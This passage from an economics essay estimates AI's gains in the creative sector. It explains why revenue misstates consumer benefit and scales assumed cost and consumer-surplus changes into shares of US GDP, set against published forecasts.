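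Suppose an employer pays $100 a month for a programming tool that saves $110 worth of work, and a hobbyist pays $10 a month for a song generator that is worth $40 to them. The programming tool earns ten times as much revenue, but the employer is only $10 better off, while the hobbyist is $30 better off. If both prices just cover the cost of running the AI, those amounts are the whole economic gain, and the song generator's is three times as large.

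Revenue is also hard to attribute to a particular use. A ChatGPT subscriber may use it mostly to write reports and occasionally to make pictures, and the same subscription covers both. The same problem arises when companies sell AI as part of a larger office software package. A fraudster who uses a song generator to flood Deezer also adds as much to the generator company's revenue as a hobbyist on the same plan.

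Even a perfect division of revenue would leave out the people who enjoy what an AI tool produces without paying for the tool. One subscriber could write a song that a million people love or a thousand songs that nobody plays.

### Set against the size of the creative sector

None of these studies measures AI's effect on the whole creative sector, but their results can be scaled up to show how large the gains could be. The first two rows below assume that costs fall by 15 per cent, the top of the range for reductions in film production time. The last assumes that AI raises consumer surplus across the sector by 7 per cent, as Reimers and Waldfogel estimate for books. It also relies on a guess that consumer surplus was originally equal to the sector's value added.

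| Assumption | Type of gain | Size relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Film and sound recording costs fall by 15% | Measured output | 0.06% |
| Costs fall by 15% across the creative sector | Measured output | 0.36% |
| Consumer surplus rises by 7% across the creative sector | Consumer surplus | 0.17% |

The first two rows show one-time gains in the level of output. These estimates are generous, because a film that takes 15 per cent less time to make does not usually cost 15 per cent less, and nobody has found savings that large across publishing, broadcasting and live performance. Even so, the larger estimate is only about half of Acemoglu's forecast of 0.66 per cent for all uses of AI over ten years, and about a quarter of Arnon's forecast of 1.5 per cent by 2035.

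The consumer gain in the last row is worth about $46 billion a year, or about 15 cents per hour of Americans' screen time. For the gain to reach a dollar an hour, AI would have to raise the surplus by about 46 per cent instead of 7.
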